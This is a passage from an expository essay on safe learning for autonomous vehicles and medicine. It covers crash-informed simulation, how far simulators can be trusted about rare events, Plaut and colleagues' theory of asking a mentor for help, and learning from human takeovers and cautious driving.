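*RCG* (2025) chooses the threatening vehicle's movements so that they resemble those in real crashes. Adding this to two existing training methods raised the learner's success rate in simulation by 9.2% on average but hardly changed its crash rate. The learner mostly got better at staying on the road, whereas policies trained without the crash data sometimes overreacted to a threat by swerving into other vehicles or off the road. Similarly, Patrikar and colleagues' system treated fewer reasonable actions as dangerous once it had access to crash reports.

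Simulation also makes better use of a vague police report than direct training can. "V1 crossed the centre line" could describe a last-moment swerve or a slow drift. A simulator can run both at a range of speeds, and the learner can practise avoiding V1 in every version. It doesn't matter much which one really happened, as long as all of them are plausible. The learner also finds its own response instead of copying the human driver's.

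### Can a simulator be right about rare events?

All these methods depend on the simulator being accurate about the events for which the least data exist. Engineers have millions of recorded hours for correcting small errors in simulated motorway cruising, but hardly any recordings of what an oncoming driver does when a car suddenly enters his lane.

Suppose real drivers make room in 90% of such encounters, but simulated drivers do so in 99%. Behind a stopped truck, braking leads to a fatal crash 5% of the time, and swerving does so whenever the oncoming driver fails to make room. In the simulator, swerving causes a fatal crash only 1% of the time, so the learner prefers it. On the road it causes one 10% of the time, twice as often as braking. The simulator overstates how often drivers make room by nine percentage points, which makes it understate the risk of swerving by a factor of ten.

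Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for the actions that score best, including any that score well only because the simulator is wrong. A sharp evasive swerve takes the car far from the recorded path, where Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rendered images deteriorate.

The two-worlds argument also applies to a simulator built from the log alone, because the simulated verge will be the same in both worlds. Li and colleagues say that World Engine can't discover a kind of danger that nobody ever recorded. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates large numbers of unseen driving states from existing logs, but the simulator's assumptions still determine what happens in those states.

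Some of those assumptions are very reliable. We know without crash records that two cars can't occupy the same space, and engineers can measure braking distances on an empty track, so simulation suits collisions better than most harms. A simulated patient has no equally clear sign of harm. The effect of a large dose of fluid on failing lungs has to be estimated from physiology, which is less exact, or from hospital records, which are confounded.

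Researchers can check a driving simulator against real crash rates. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* did this for a single roundabout and found 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km in simulation, compared with 1.21 in reality. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled police reports from 2016 to 2020. The agreement is close, but it counts as a test only if nobody tuned the simulator to the same figures. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, and a car that drives unlike any of them may provoke reactions that the roundabout data don't include.

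Another check is to recreate simulated dangers with real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) did this for two scenarios on a closed road. The test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, and it did not change course in 9 of 15 runs in which a scooter sped up as the vehicle turned left. The runs show that these two scenarios are hard for a real car, but the paper goes further and calls them definitive evidence that its scenarios identify physical risks. With so few runs, the true failure rates could be anywhere from about 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. The runs also can't show how often such situations arise.

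Finding faults requires a less accurate simulator than estimating risks does. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track among randomly varied traffic. It crashed in many different ways, and the researchers told Autoware's developers about a problem it had at a small roundabout, which the developers then fixed. The fix was worthwhile even if the simulated crash rate was wrong, because engineers could examine the fault themselves.

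A simulator also has to produce individual futures instead of an average. Suppose an oncoming car has a 95% chance of staying in its lane and a 5% chance of drifting three metres into the learner's lane. The average prediction is a harmless drift of 15 cm. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the average next state cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. The paper defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent can't leave and that doesn't contain its goal. World Engine's traffic model avoids this problem by sampling separate possible futures, although it still has to sample the dangerous ones often enough.

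### A mathematical model of asking for help

People can know things that are in neither the log nor the simulator. A local driver may know about a ditch because her neighbour's tractor got stuck in it. Deciding when to ask her is difficult, because the agent must ask often enough to avoid fatal mistakes but not so often that it becomes useless.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem mathematically. At each step, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore a product:

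μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of its own. Suppose the mentor's payoff is 0.999999 at every step and the agent's is 0.99999. After 100,000 steps, the mentor has a 90% chance of having avoided catastrophe, compared with 37% for the agent. Yet the average difference in payoff per step is only nine in a million. Standard theory requires only that this average shrink towards zero, whereas Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to do so.

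The agent never observes a payoff. In reality, people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The method learns only from the mentor's answers, so nothing has to go wrong for it to learn.

It can use those answers elsewhere because of an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where π_m is the mentor's policy and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. The left side is how much the agent risks by doing in x what the mentor would do in x′. If L is 0.0001 per km/h, an agent travelling at 65 km/h that copies what the mentor did at 60 gives up at most 0.0005 of its chance of survival.

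The assumption depends on what counts as similar. Two camera images can be identical except for a small red light, and copying the action from one to the other could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues require only that the inequality holds under some description of the situations, which the agent doesn't have to know. For driving, that description would have to treat a change in the light's colour as a large difference.

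### Why rare questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalisation, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help indefinitely or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

In a simplified example, an agent faces 10,000 situations so different from one another that an answer about one doesn't help with the rest. Each situation has two possible actions. One is safe, the other has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each action is equally likely to be the safe one. A guess therefore has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the mentor always picks the safe action. If the agent asks the mentor about 1,000 situations and guesses in the other 9,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.995^9,000, or about 1 in 40 billion billion. Even if it asks about 99% of the situations, it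 has to guess in 100, and its chance is only 61%.

Occasional questions are enough if the mentor follows a rule that can be learned from a limited number of examples. Suppose he brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is shorter than a certain distance. Once he has braked at 30 metres and kept going at 50, the agent can work out what he would do at 20 or 60. It needs to ask only about gaps between 30 and 50 metres, and each answer narrows that range.

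The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of situations for which the family allows every combination of actions. It is 1 for rules of this kind, because none of them brakes at the longer of two gaps but not at the shorter. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations contain some randomness, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings both the total regret and the share of steps with a question towards zero as T grows. Without that randomness, an adversary could place every new gap in the middle of the range still in doubt and force a question each time.

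The condition on randomness is that no set of situations may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all situations were equally likely. With σ = 0.1, a set that makes up 1% of the possibilities can occur at most 10% of the time.

The algorithm does not need randomness if the family of rules has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one of the rules is correct. The dimension is infinite for the braking rule because the adversary can halve the range forever.

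These results are encouraging, but the agent has to know the right family of rules beforehand. If the mentor also considers ice and the agent considers only rules about distance, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be equally careless. And because the results describe what happens as T grows, they don't give the number of questions that a particular car or hospital would need.

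The 2024 model measures the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it ignores how one action can leave the agent with worse options later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to sequences of decisions with irreversible effects and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the rate of questions both fall to zero. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high rewards while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment where nobody resets it after a mistake.

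### A mentor who has stopped answering

Each entry in a log pairs a situation with what somebody did in it, which is the same information an agent gets when it asks a mentor for help. With a log, however, the agent can't ask about new situations. If a new situation is close enough to a recorded one, the agent can copy the recorded action. Otherwise, it can only guess or fall back on pessimism.

The braking rule shows how much the silence costs. Suppose the log contains 1,000 gaps chosen at random, and for each one whether the driver braked. About 0.2% of new gaps will fall in the range where the log leaves the right action in doubt. Over the next million gaps, an agent with only the log has to guess about 2,000 times. An agent that can still ask will need only about 14 answers, because each one shrinks the range for good. (By local generalisation, wrong guesses so close to the threshold do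 little harm. They would matter far more if the log had no drives on ice and the next million gaps included some.)

An agent that asks for help therefore gets advice in the situations where it needs it, which a log may not cover because it records only where people happened to drive. The impossibility result also applies to the log, which contains a fixed number of answers and so covers a smaller share of the agent's decisions the longer the agent is in use.

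Logs are also a worse source of guidance than the mentor in the theory, who follows one fixed policy. They record the actions of many people, including those who crashed. Some of these people were reacting to things nobody recorded, whereas a live mentor can explain why he would slow down.

Asking a mentor for help is more useful when there is more time. In the sepsis data, doctors' decisions were four hours apart, which gives a program plenty of time to ask about an unfamiliar patient. In the dashcam tests, the best system gave an average warning of 1.3 seconds, which may be less time than a driver needs just to react, so a mentor in a moving car has to step in without waiting to be asked.

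### Blocking, takeovers and signs of caution

In *Trial without Error* (2017), an early experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a second program took over the blocking by imitating the person's decisions. It prevented every simple catastrophe but only reduced the number of more complex ones, because the learning program found situations that the blocking program misjudged.

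Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would need too much human labour in harder settings. For example, if a car attempts a certain fatal manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours, somebody has to supervise 100,000 hours of driving to block it 100 times.

Later work tried to use less of people's time. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, and calls for an intervention when it ends up in one. It still needs thousands of labels that mark states as reversible or not. Calling for help after entering an irreversible state works only if a person can undo the damage, for example by setting a fallen robot back on its feet. When the catastrophe is a death, the agent has to ask for help before it happens.

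Drivers of partly automated cars already take over without being asked, and manufacturers can record these takeovers. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving model on them. In simulation, simply imitating the takeovers raised the model's success rate to 75.3% across five kinds of difficult scenario, and the paper's own method did better. In one test, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original model braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared, less than half of what a firm stop needs, and hit her. After training, it responded earlier.

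A system that copies human takeovers may learn to react too late, because people usually take over once the danger is plain. By then, the best response may be an emergency stop that would have been unnecessary two seconds earlier. The moments before the takeover, when the car should already have slowed down, are often more useful to learn from. A takeover also does not prove that a crash was coming, since some drivers take over out of nervousness.

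Even drivers who never touch an emergency control show what they consider dangerous. Most people slow down beside a row of parked cars where a child might run out, though nearly all of them pass without incident. The slowing looks like wasted time if judged only by outcomes, but a learning system that treats it as a sign of danger can try to infer what risk would justify it.

Suppose slowing down adds three seconds to a trip, and drivers value their time at $20 an hour and avoiding a death at $10 million. Three seconds are then worth about 1.7 cents, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one death per 600 million passes. Someone who had only outcome data would need about 1.8 billion passes without a death to rule out a risk that small. Drivers don't do this calculation at the wheel, and the result depends on the assumed values. But their caution can contain information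 about dangers far too rare to appear in the log, because they learn about danger from parents, instructors and news reports as well as from their own trips.

Human caution is an unreliable signal of danger. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, so a learner might infer that the cameras are dangerous. People can also grow careless about real hazards that are familiar to them, especially after a few near-misses. And they show no caution towards problems that only machines have.
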